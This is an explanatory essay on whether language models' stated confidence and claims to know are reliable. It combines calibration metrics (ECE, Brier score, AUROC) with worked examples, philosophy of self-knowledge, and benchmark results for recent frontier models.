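# Whether an AI model's stated confidence can be as reliable as its answers

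## What does a language model claim when it says it is confident or that it knows?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. When it answers a question, it can also say that the answer is right, that it knows, or that it is 90% sure. These statements matter because readers often have little else by which to judge the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users, and the automated agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text and none of the numbers inside the network. Someone who asks about a drug dose and reads "I'm certain" has to decide how much to trust that statement.

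The tools for measuring such confidence are older than language models. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts, intended for weather forecasters, which machine learning researchers later adopted. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, applied it to confidence that a model states in words. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to add a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" to its arithmetic answers. Philosophers have asked a similar question about people for much longer: when does someone who knows something also know that they are right about it? Both kinds of work can help only once it is clear what a model's comment about its confidence or knowledge claims, and these claims differ more than their wording suggests.

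### One answer, five claims

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra". This first-order answer is a claim about Australia, so whether it is true doesn't depend on anything about the model.

"My answer is right" is a claim about the model's output, and it is true if whatever the model answered is true. It is a different claim from the answer itself, though the two are easy to confuse because, given that the model answered "Canberra", they are either both true or both false. Had the model answered "Sydney", Canberra would still be the capital, but "my answer is right" would be false. Checking the correctness claim therefore requires knowing both what the capital is and what the model answered. The model's answer is easy to identify here, but it may be harder to identify in a long response with several qualifications.

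A model that says "I know it" claims more than that its answer is true. The claim is false whenever the answer is false, since nobody can know a falsehood, but it can also be false when the answer is true. If a system asked for Australia's capital picks an Australian city at random and lands on Canberra, it is right without knowing it. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires besides truth. Arguably, a plain answer already carries the claim to know. According to the "knowledge rule" of assertion, which Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, cites from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, one should assert only what one knows. If readers hold a model to that rule, a flat "Canberra" already implies that the model knows the answer, and adding "I know it" only makes this explicit.

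"I am 90% sure" has two readings. Read literally, it reports a credence, which is the mental state of believing something to a certain degree. The statement is then true if the model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, even if the answer is wrong. A model with that credence in "Sydney" as the capital of Australia would report its confidence correctly despite naming the wrong city. It is unclear whether models have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, that such states plausibly exist, and that the evidence so far is inconclusive. If models have no credences, then no literal "I am 90% sure" from a model is true, even when the number is useful.

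On the other reading, the number is a forecast for the reader to use, like a 90% chance of rain. A forecast of this sort isn't true or false by itself, and we can only score it over many cases. Most of the measurement work needs only this reading. But Keeling and Street note that the researchers often say they want honest models, and honesty requires the literal reading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could match its confidence to its accuracy by imitating a well-calibrated person, without having that person's beliefs.

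A model's claim is even less precise when it states its confidence in words, such as "fairly confident." *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

The last claim, "answers like this one are right 90% of the time", is a statistic about a class of answers. It is true if nine in ten of them are true, so one wrong answer doesn't disprove it. The difficulty is deciding which answers are "like this one", because every question belongs to many classes and the share of correct answers differs from one class to the next. Lin and colleagues faced this problem when they needed confidence labels for training. They measured how often GPT-3 correctly answered each kind of arithmetic problem, and used that share as the label for every problem of that kind. They acknowledge that this method might give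 10 × 10 = 100 a low confidence, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. The label would be accurate for two-digit multiplications as a class but misleading for that particular problem.

| Claim | What makes it true | Can it be true if the answer is false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Canberra is the capital | No |
| "My answer is right" | What the model answered is true | No |
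| "I know it" | The answer is true, and whatever else knowledge requires is in place | No |
| "I am 90% sure" | As a report: the model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer. As a forecast: nothing, it only earns a score | As a report, yes |
| "Answers like this one are right 90% of the time" | 90% of the answers in the class are true | Yes |

### Where the answer comes from, and where the number comes from

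A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability that this token comes next. The software then draws one token by a lottery weighted with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In Keeling and Street's example the input "Who directed Fight Club?" may yield "David", and the same question with "David" added may yield "Fincher". The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

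$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the text before the answer, *y* is the answer, and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th of its *T* tokens. If "David" had a probability of 0.8 and "Fincher" after it had 0.95 (invented figures), the probability of the whole answer would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Each further token can only lower the product, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by the *T*-th root of the product, which is 0.87 here.

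Nobody has shown how to get from the 0.76 to the model's confidence that Fincher directed the film. The 0.76 is the probability of a string of tokens, and the probability of the answer is divided among different strings, such as "David Fincher", "Fincher did" and "It was David Fincher". Lin and colleagues observe that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, every paraphrase may have a low probability. Keeling and Street consider three ways to fix this for a yes/no question. The first is to take the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim too. The second is to add the probabilities of all the affirmations, but some probability goes to stray tokens such as "triangle", so the affirmations and denials don't sum to 1. The third is to divide by the total probability of the affirmations and denials. That leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude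 to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

Token probabilities also change with things that have no bearing on the film. One is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the whole distribution and that the user can often choose. Another is the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers of five freely downloadable models to four sets of questions and changed only the preceding text, so the accuracy of the answers stayed the same. The length-adjusted token probability averaged 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the original prompt, which also asked for a statement of confidence.

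After writing "David Fincher", the model generates "Confidence: 90" the same way it generated the name, and the "90" is another token with its own probability. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, computes the probability the model gives each token from 0 to 100 in the slot after "Confidence:". A model might give "90" a probability of 0.5, "95" 0.3 and "80" 0.2, and the user sees a single draw. If that draw is "90", there are three different quantities: the 90% on the screen, the 50% chance that the screen would show 90%, and the 0.76 probability of the name. No step in the procedure copies the name's probability into the text. Keeling and Street also conclude that one reported number can't directly indicate a credence, even if the model has one, since another draw could have produced a different report.

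The stated number may still be informative. When the model generates it, the input includes both the question and the answer, and the network may already have computed something about how good the answer is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 study, found that activity in the network just after the answer helps predict the stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities predict. Measurement is still needed to tell whether the stated confidence is related to the answer's correctness.

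### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

In a set of *N* answers, each answer has a stated confidence *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of their stated confidence. Calibration is how well the stated confidences match the outcomes. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right.

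Few answers in a test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into *M* bins, commonly ten of equal width, and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc(*B*ₘ) is the accuracy in bin *m* and conf(*B*ₘ) the mean confidence there. Zero is best. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

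The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Its advantage is that exaggerating confidence worsens a model's expected score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one that states 1 can expect a worse score of 0.30. Stating 0.7 gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of 0.1875, the score a model can expect if it guesses blindly among four options and states 25% each time.

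Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model can exaggerate all of them and keep the same AUROC as long as their order doesn't change.

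An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three models answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right. The first states 70% every time. The second states 90% on fifty questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% on the other fifty, of which it gets 25 right. The third states 99% where the second states 90%, and 95% where the second states 50%.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
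|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% or 95% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The third sorts its answers as well as the second does, but a reader who trusted its numbers would hardly ever check anything. The Brier score penalises both faults because, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. Resolution measures how well a model separates groups of answers with different success rates, and it is subtracted from the score. It is zero for the first model and 0.04 for the other two, which brings the second down to 0.17. The third has a calibration penalty of about 0.105 added. A perfectly calibrated model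 can therefore have a Brier score well above zero, so the score alone doesn't show which fault a model has.

### Why one answer cannot be calibrated

A single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome makes a stated confidence of 90% correct or mistaken. If a model says "Canberra, 90%" and Canberra is right, that does not make the 90% correct, and a wrong answer of "Sydney, 90%" would not make it mistaken. Each answer can be given a Brier score (0.01 for Canberra and 0.81 for Sydney), but even a perfectly calibrated model will score 0.81 on one in ten of its 90% answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accordingly call calibration a "population-level property".

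Calibration is measured over a population of questions, so the result depends on which questions count as "like this one." Imagine a model that states 80% confidence in every answer, and a test that is half geography, where it gets 95% right, and half arithmetic, where it gets 65% right. Over the whole test it is perfectly calibrated. For a user who asks only arithmetic questions, it is overconfident by 15 points, and the published figure would not show this. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore applies only to that model with a particular way of asking for its confidence and a particular set of questions.

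### The question in these terms

Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 95% of the time. Can a user trust what the model says about those answers as much as the answers themselves? For the correctness claim and the knowledge claim, that depends on whether they are true as often as the answers are. For stated confidence, it depends on whether the confidence is calibrated and distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the questions this user will ask.

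Scores can't settle whether good grounds for an answer are also good grounds for claims about that answer. From "Canberra is the capital" and "I answered Canberra" it follows that the answer was right. It sounds odd to accept both premises and hesitate over the conclusion, yet the premises seem to come from looking at Australia and at the answer, without any separate check on the model. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long argued about such inferences, and four of their ideas are relevant here. The first is that knowledge takes more than being right. Closure, in the version Alspector-Kelly uses, is the principle that someone who knows one thing, and believes another because it follows from the first, knows the second too. Transmission is stronger, since it requires that the conclusion is known or justified *because* the premise is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia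 of Philosophy's entry on transmission (2013), circular reasoning can block this even for someone who has justification for the premise and sees the inference. Entitlement is a right to rely on something, such as one's eyesight or perhaps a model, without first having evidence that it is reliable.

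## If the answers are reliable, how reliable is the claim that they are right?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and adds "my answer is right" after every answer. The added sentence is true 800 times and false 200 times, so it is true as often as the answers are. This doesn't depend on how the model works, since a program that pasted the same sentence under every answer would be right just as often.

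If the model instead adds "I know it" every time, that claim can be true at most 80% of the time. It is false for the 200 wrong answers and for any answer the model got right by luck. If 50 of the 800 right answers were lucky guesses (an invented figure), "I know it" would be true 750 times, or 75% of the time. How far this rate falls below the model's accuracy in practice depends on what knowledge requires besides truth.

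### Claims made after only some answers

A model need not vouch for everything it writes. Let *S* be the set of answers after which it claims to be right, and P(*S*) the share of all its answers that belong to this set. The share of its claims that are true is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S) = \frac{P(\text{correct and } S)}{P(S)}$$

This is higher than the accuracy only if the claims fall on right answers more often than they would by chance. The covariance measures how much more often:

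$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{correct}, S) = P(\text{correct and } S) - P(\text{correct})\,P(S)$$

The product at the end is how often a claim and a right answer would coincide if the model scattered its claims at random. Since P(correct) is the accuracy, rearranging the second equation and putting the result into the first gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S) = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{correct}, S)}{P(S)}$$

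Suppose the model claims to be right after 700 of its 1,000 answers. If it picks the 700 at random, about 560 of the claims will be true, the same 80% as for its answers overall. If instead 665 of the 700 answers are right, the covariance is 0.665 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.105. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.15, and adding that to 0.8 shows that the claims are true 95% of the time. The covariance can also be negative. A model might claim to be right most often on trick questions, where a familiar wrong answer comes easily. If only 525 of the 700 answers were right, its claims would be true 75% of the time, compared with 80% for its answers overall.

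So a correctness claim can be more reliable than the answers, but only if the model is more likely to make it when an answer is right than when it is wrong. The same goes for knowledge claims. If the model knows 640 of the 665 right answers in the good case, "I know it" is true for 91% of the answers it accompanies, although only 80% of all the model's answers are right. However, the model makes no claim about 135 of its right answers.

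### What the claim adds for a reader

A reader who knows that a model is right 80% of the time starts with odds of 4 to 1 that any given answer is right. If the model always says "my answer is right", those odds don't change, because the model would have said the same after a wrong answer. The claim doesn't reveal the model's accuracy either, since a model that got only 300 of 1,000 questions right could make it after every answer.

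The selective model's claim raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 19:1, which is the 95% from before. The model makes the claim for 665 of the 800 right answers (83%) and only 35 of the 200 wrong ones (17.5%), so the claim is 4.75 times as likely after a right answer. If the model makes no claim, the probability that its answer is right falls to 45%, since 135 of the remaining 300 answers are right.

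Stated confidence works the same way. Three models could get the same 800 of 1,000 questions right but state different confidence in their answers. One always says 100%, and another always says 80%. The third says 95% on 700 questions, of which it gets 665 right, and 45% on the other 300, of which it gets 135 right. The last column of the table is based on a reader who has time to check 300 answers and starts with the least confident ones, choosing at random among ties.

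| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers found in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | about 60 of 200 |
| Always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | about 60 of 200 |
| 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.1075 | 0.83 | 165 of 200 |

The first two Brier scores are 200/1,000 = 0.20 and 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The third is

$$\frac{665 \times 0.05^2 + 35 \times 0.95^2 + 135 \times 0.55^2 + 165 \times 0.45^2}{1000} = 0.1075$$

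The third model's 800 right and 200 wrong answers form 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gives the right answer higher confidence in 665 × 165 = 109,725 of these pairs and gives both answers the same confidence in another 45,550. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (109,725 + 22,775) / 160,000, or about 0.83.

The step from 0.20 to 0.16 requires only the model's overall accuracy, not any information about which answers are wrong. A model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding mistakes, like the model in the earlier example whose confidence was always 70%. The further step to 0.1075 requires distinguishing answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The size of this step is the earlier covariance, 0.105, times the difference in accuracy between the two groups of answers,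 0.5.

### Answering a question about oneself by looking at the world

Adding "I'm right" to every answer is close to how people find out what they believe, according to a well-known account. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers the same facts as someone who is asked whether there will be one, and doesn't search their own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because the person looks through the belief at what it is about.

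Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011) discusses a rule that Alex Byrne derived from Evans's remark: "If p, believe that you believe that p." Here *p* can be any statement, such as "it is raining". To follow the rule, a person checks whether it is raining and, if they judge that it is, concludes "I believe that it is raining". Anyone who reasons this way already believes that it is raining, so the conclusion is true even if they are wrong about the weather.

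A person who followed this rule on the 1,000 questions would therefore make 1,000 true claims of the form "I believe that...", 200 of which would report false beliefs. The reliability of these claims doesn't come from the reliability of the answers, because each claim is true whether or not the answer is. Gibbons (2018) argues similarly in *Introspecting knowledge* that someone with an unjustified, false belief can still know that they have it, so the justification for "I believe it" can't come from the justification for the belief.

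Gibbons argues that people also find out what they know by thinking about the world. Asked "Do you know where the keys are?", most people say "Yeah" and add that the keys are on the dining room table, answering a question about themselves by thinking about the keys. In his view, the knowledge itself is then both the person's reason for believing that they know and what makes that belief true.

Gibbons argues that a person's claim to be right can be legitimate, using the idea of safety, the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false. Suppose someone looks at a door and knows that it is open. If knowledge requires safety, there is no similar situation in which they would think the door was open when it was shut. Suppose they also believe that they know it is open. The most obvious way for this second belief to be false is for the door to be shut, but their knowledge already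 rules that out, both in fact and in similar situations. Gibbons concludes that the second belief is "at least roughly as safe" as the knowledge it rests on. The "roughly" is needed because "I know" could also be false in a similar situation where the door was open but the person was right by luck. He doesn't claim that everyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

Gibbons argues that people may answer a question about their own mind by thinking about a door because the same reasons bear on both questions. Suppose someone believes that the building in front of them is a barn, and then learns that half the apparent barns in the neighbourhood are only facades. They should give up the belief because they weren't in a position to know it, even though they haven't learned that it is false. If any reason to think "I don't know this" is also a reason to stop believing it, a person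 can't reasonably hold on to the belief while denying that they know it.

If an answer is known, the claim to know it is about as secure as the answer itself, but if the answer is false, the same method leads to a false "I know". Gibbons accepts this and compares the error to other mistakes about one's own mind, such as taking a wish for a belief. He doesn't think such mistakes threaten self-knowledge in ordinary cases. That may be enough for the person who knows, but someone reading a model's output sees the same "I know" whether the answer is right or wrong.

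Using the method on every answer one gives amounts to making the blanket claim from the start of this section, with a covariance of zero. The claims become selective only if thinking about the question sometimes fails to settle it. Tang points out in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs* that a person who considers whether *p* and concludes that it could go either way has learned that they don't believe *p*. A model taking a multiple-choice test has to pick an option every time, but it might settle on an answer to 700 questions and guess on the other 300. If it claimed to know only the 700, its claims could be more reliable than its answers, and all of that advantage would come from thinking about the questions.

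### Is it a good inference?

The method may produce true claims without justifying them. Barnett argues in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* that an inference justifies its conclusion only if the premise is strong evidence for it, and that *p* is often weak evidence that any particular person believes *p*. Unless you are an expert on the weather, the fact that it will rain is weak evidence that you believe it will. Byrne's rule never fails because people can apply it only to what they already believe, but for Barnett that kind of reliability isn't enough to justify the conclusion.

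One response is to deny that there is any inference to justify. According to *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, a single mental act can be both the judgement that it will rain and the attribution of that belief to oneself. Another response is to accept the inference and explain why people may make it. The philosopher Richard Moran suggested that I may answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by weighing the reasons for rain if I am entitled to assume that my belief is whatever this weighing concludes. Neta, in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, finds this plausible but incomplete, because something about a person has to entitle them to that assumption. The entitlement may be stronger for some people or topics than for others.

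Barnett's objection applies to "I believe it" and, to the extent that knowledge claims involve belief, to "I know it". It has much less force against "my answer is right", because that claim has a second premise, which is what the model answered. Byrne's rule lacks this premise, and anyone can read it from the output.

### Does the question create the belief?

Gertler's own objection is that the method can produce a belief where there was none. Someone who has no view about the weather is asked "Do you believe that it is raining?", looks out of the window, sees rain and says "yes". That answer is true when they give it, but it would have been false when they heard the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You end up with a true belief about your toes, but you don't find out whether they were already wiggling.

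An obvious repair is to forbid new evidence, so that the person has to answer from what they already have in mind. That seems to work for a question such as whether there are bicycles on the moon, which few people have considered but most can quickly answer from what they know about the moon. Gertler replies that this abandons the method, because to set aside new evidence, the person has to distinguish it from what was already in their mind, and so has to attend to their mind as well as to the moon.

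Even reviewing old evidence may not lead a person to the belief they actually have. In Gertler's main example, Nick grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows there is no evidence for this, and if he considers the question he will sincerely say spilled salt is harmless. Yet whenever he spills some, he has a sense of doom and feels compelled to drop a pinch over his shoulder. Gertler thinks he still believes the superstition, and that he could discover this by imagining the salt falling and noticing his dread, but not by thinking about salt and luck.

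The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) suggests a reply for the method's defenders, who may only want to explain how a person can come to know what they believe by a method that nobody else could use on them. Looking out of the window and concluding "I believe that it is raining" arguably gives such knowledge, even if the belief is new. The reply doesn't fully answer Gertler's objection, since the method still can't show what someone believed when the question came up.

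Gertler's objection applies in full when a model considers a question again to support a claim about the past, such as "I already knew that" or "I was sure when I answered". But "My answer is right" only requires that the earlier answer be true, so reconsidering the question can help. Suppose a model says Australia's capital is Sydney, is asked whether it is sure, reconsiders and settles on Canberra. It has learned little about what, if anything, it believed a moment ago, but it can now say correctly that its answer was wrong. New evidence makes reconsidering a better way to check an old answer, even though it makes it a worse way to uncover an old belief. If reconsidering reverses wrong answers more often than right ones, the answers that the model still says are right will be more reliable than the original answers.

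Nick's case raises a different worry, about how a system will act. His statement that salt is harmless is true, so people can rely on it to learn about salt, but not to predict what he will do at dinner. Similarly, a model's correct answer to a direct question may not show what it will assume in a longer task.

### Why looking outward gives no number

Someone who considers whether it will rain can conclude "yes", "no" or "I can't tell", but none of these is a degree of confidence. A person who says "yes" might be 70% or 99% sure. Tang asks whether some other question about the world could supply the number, and the natural candidate is "How likely is rain?" But if "80% likely" just means "I am 80% confident", the person has answered a question about themselves. For the method to work, the likelihood must be a fact about the world that someone can consider without first consulting their own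 confidence. Tang tries three kinds of probability and finds that each can differ from a person's confidence, even when the person knows how confident they are.

Relative frequency, the share of cases in which something happens, doesn't work as a measure of confidence in events that happen only once. Someone can be 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang without thinking that it did so in 80% of cases. Relative frequency also fails as a measure of confidence for a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Someone who doesn't know which should be 50% confident of heads, even though they know that the coin will land heads either always or never.

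Objective chance, the tendency of a particular event to occur, makes sense for single events but has the same trouble with the coin. Tang adds a case that closely resembles a user reading a model's output. Jack has no idea whether a statement is true. Sue then asserts it, and because he knows she is right 60% of the time, he reasonably becomes 60% confident. If asked for the objective chance that the statement is true, he should still say he doesn't know. Of the statements Sue asserts, 60% might have a chance of 1 and the other 40% a chance of 0, in which case none has a chance of 0.6.

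The most promising candidate is epistemic probability, which is how strongly a person's evidence supports a statement. It gives the right figure for the coin and for Jack. But people forget their evidence. Tang imagines becoming 80% confident of something because a fairly reliable person said it, and still being 70% confident today with no memory of where the confidence came from, and so no evidence to consult. A language model that answers without looking anything up is in a similar position, because it generally can't go back to the texts it learned from.

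People can also be unsure what their evidence shows. In another of Tang's examples, a trainee doctor can't tell from the test results whether a tumour is benign. A senior colleague with the same results says that a benign tumour is either "very likely" or "very unlikely", but a noise keeps the trainee from hearing which. The trainee now knows that the evidence points strongly one way or the other, but is still about 50% confident. The same mismatch occurs in mathematics. On the usual account, any evidence supports a mathematical truth to degree 1 and a mathematical falsehood to degree 0, so someone who is fairly confident of a difficult theorem can't get that confidence from its epistemic probability. This applies to all the arithmetic problems on which Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence.

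The 80% in the 1,000-question example is like Jack's 60%. It describes how often this model is right on questions of this sort. No fact about Australia makes it 80% likely that Canberra is the capital, so the model could not find the figure by considering only the question. To state 95% for some answers and 45% for others, the model would also need some sign of which answers are more likely to be wrong, perhaps the topic or some trace of how it arrived at the answer. In either case, the number depends on information about the model as well as about the world.

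## How well does stated confidence match accuracy in current models?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked models whether an answer they had just given was true, and measured their confidence by the probability of the token "True". It found that large models could judge their answers well if the question came in the right format. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) had models write their confidence as text and found that it was often too high, though less so in more capable models. The best models have since become fairly well calibrated on some tests, but they are still far too confident on harder questions. Small open-weight models often state near-certainty whether they are right or wrong.

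### Fifteen frontier models on one test

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions themselves and keep them private, so that no model can learn the answers in training. Fifty questions describe physical situations, such as what happens to a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom when someone turns the mug upside down on a table. Another fifty are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer, and fifty more are about the exact wording of well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The remaining fifty are supposed to be unknowable, like the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

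The models had to answer each question with a letter and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Under the instructions, 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model took the test three times. A human volunteer took it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

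| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
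| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The five models at the bottom scored worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but that baseline can be misleading. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says 67% would also score worse, at 0.22, although it is perfectly calibrated and far more useful than a blind guesser. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence helped to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about as well by stating the same confidence every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better.

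ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores hardly show this, since Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tie at 0.103 and both scores vary from run to run by more than any difference between them. But Claude reached that score with fewer right answers. Its stated confidence improved on the constant by 0.079, and Gemini's by only 0.040. The volunteer's improved on it by 0.103, more than any model's.

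Some of this success may have been easy to achieve. A model that identifies the kiosk question as unknowable can give 25% confidence there and 95% on the calculations, and earn a good score without being able to tell which of its calculations are wrong. Models tended to give 25% on the unknowable questions. The stronger ones got far more than a quarter of these right (the volunteer got 28%), so the answer options probably contained clues. This made those models underconfident on the unknowable questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy barely rose with its confidence.

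Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same release, and each Claude Opus beat the Claude Sonnet released closest to it. Newer models didn't always do better. Flash-Lite was among the most recent models tested and came last by a wide margin. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and the top models in this test already have successors.

### Harder questions and wrong answer keys

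Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look much worse calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam than on ConfidenceBench. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that includes only those that leading models of the time had failed. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from the company Scale AI, dated 18 February 2026. Claude's calibration error on the exam is 46 points, compared with an ECE of 7 on ConfidenceBench, and Gemini's is 50, compared with 9.

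| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

If all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, adding its accuracy to its calibration error gives roughly its average stated confidence. The result is approximate because there are several ways to calculate calibration error. Accuracy differs tenfold between the top and the bottom of the table, while the sum stays between 80 and 96. So Gemini's calibration error seems to be smaller than Llama's because Gemini is right more often, not because it expresses more doubt.

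These errors are larger than a user should expect on ordinary questions, because the compilers chose questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model says it is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On a test made up of only those 100 questions, it would appear overconfident by 90 points. Later models make some of the same mistakes as earlier ones, so the selection probably still inflates their measured errors, though by less.

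Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's own team partly confirmed this. If 30% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with full confidence will appear overconfident by about 30 points. The problem occurs in simpler tests too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a study of September 2026, put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. When every supposed error was checked by hand, three of Claude's and four of DeepSeek's turned out to be correct answers. The study also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed.

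The reports, or system cards, that laboratories publish with each major model may use "calibration" in a looser sense. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview counts calibration as part of honesty and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model can avoid guessing by declining to answer, but that doesn't show whether it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

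### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four such models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used five sets of questions, including school science (ARC-Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

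For three of the models, calibration error fell almost linearly as accuracy rose across the question sets, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. A model that always gave 95% confidence would produce the same correlation, because its error would be 95 minus its accuracy. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, and it stayed better calibrated on the hard sets. Each correlation is based on only five question sets, but the correlations are consistent with the nearly constant sums on Humanity's Last Exam.

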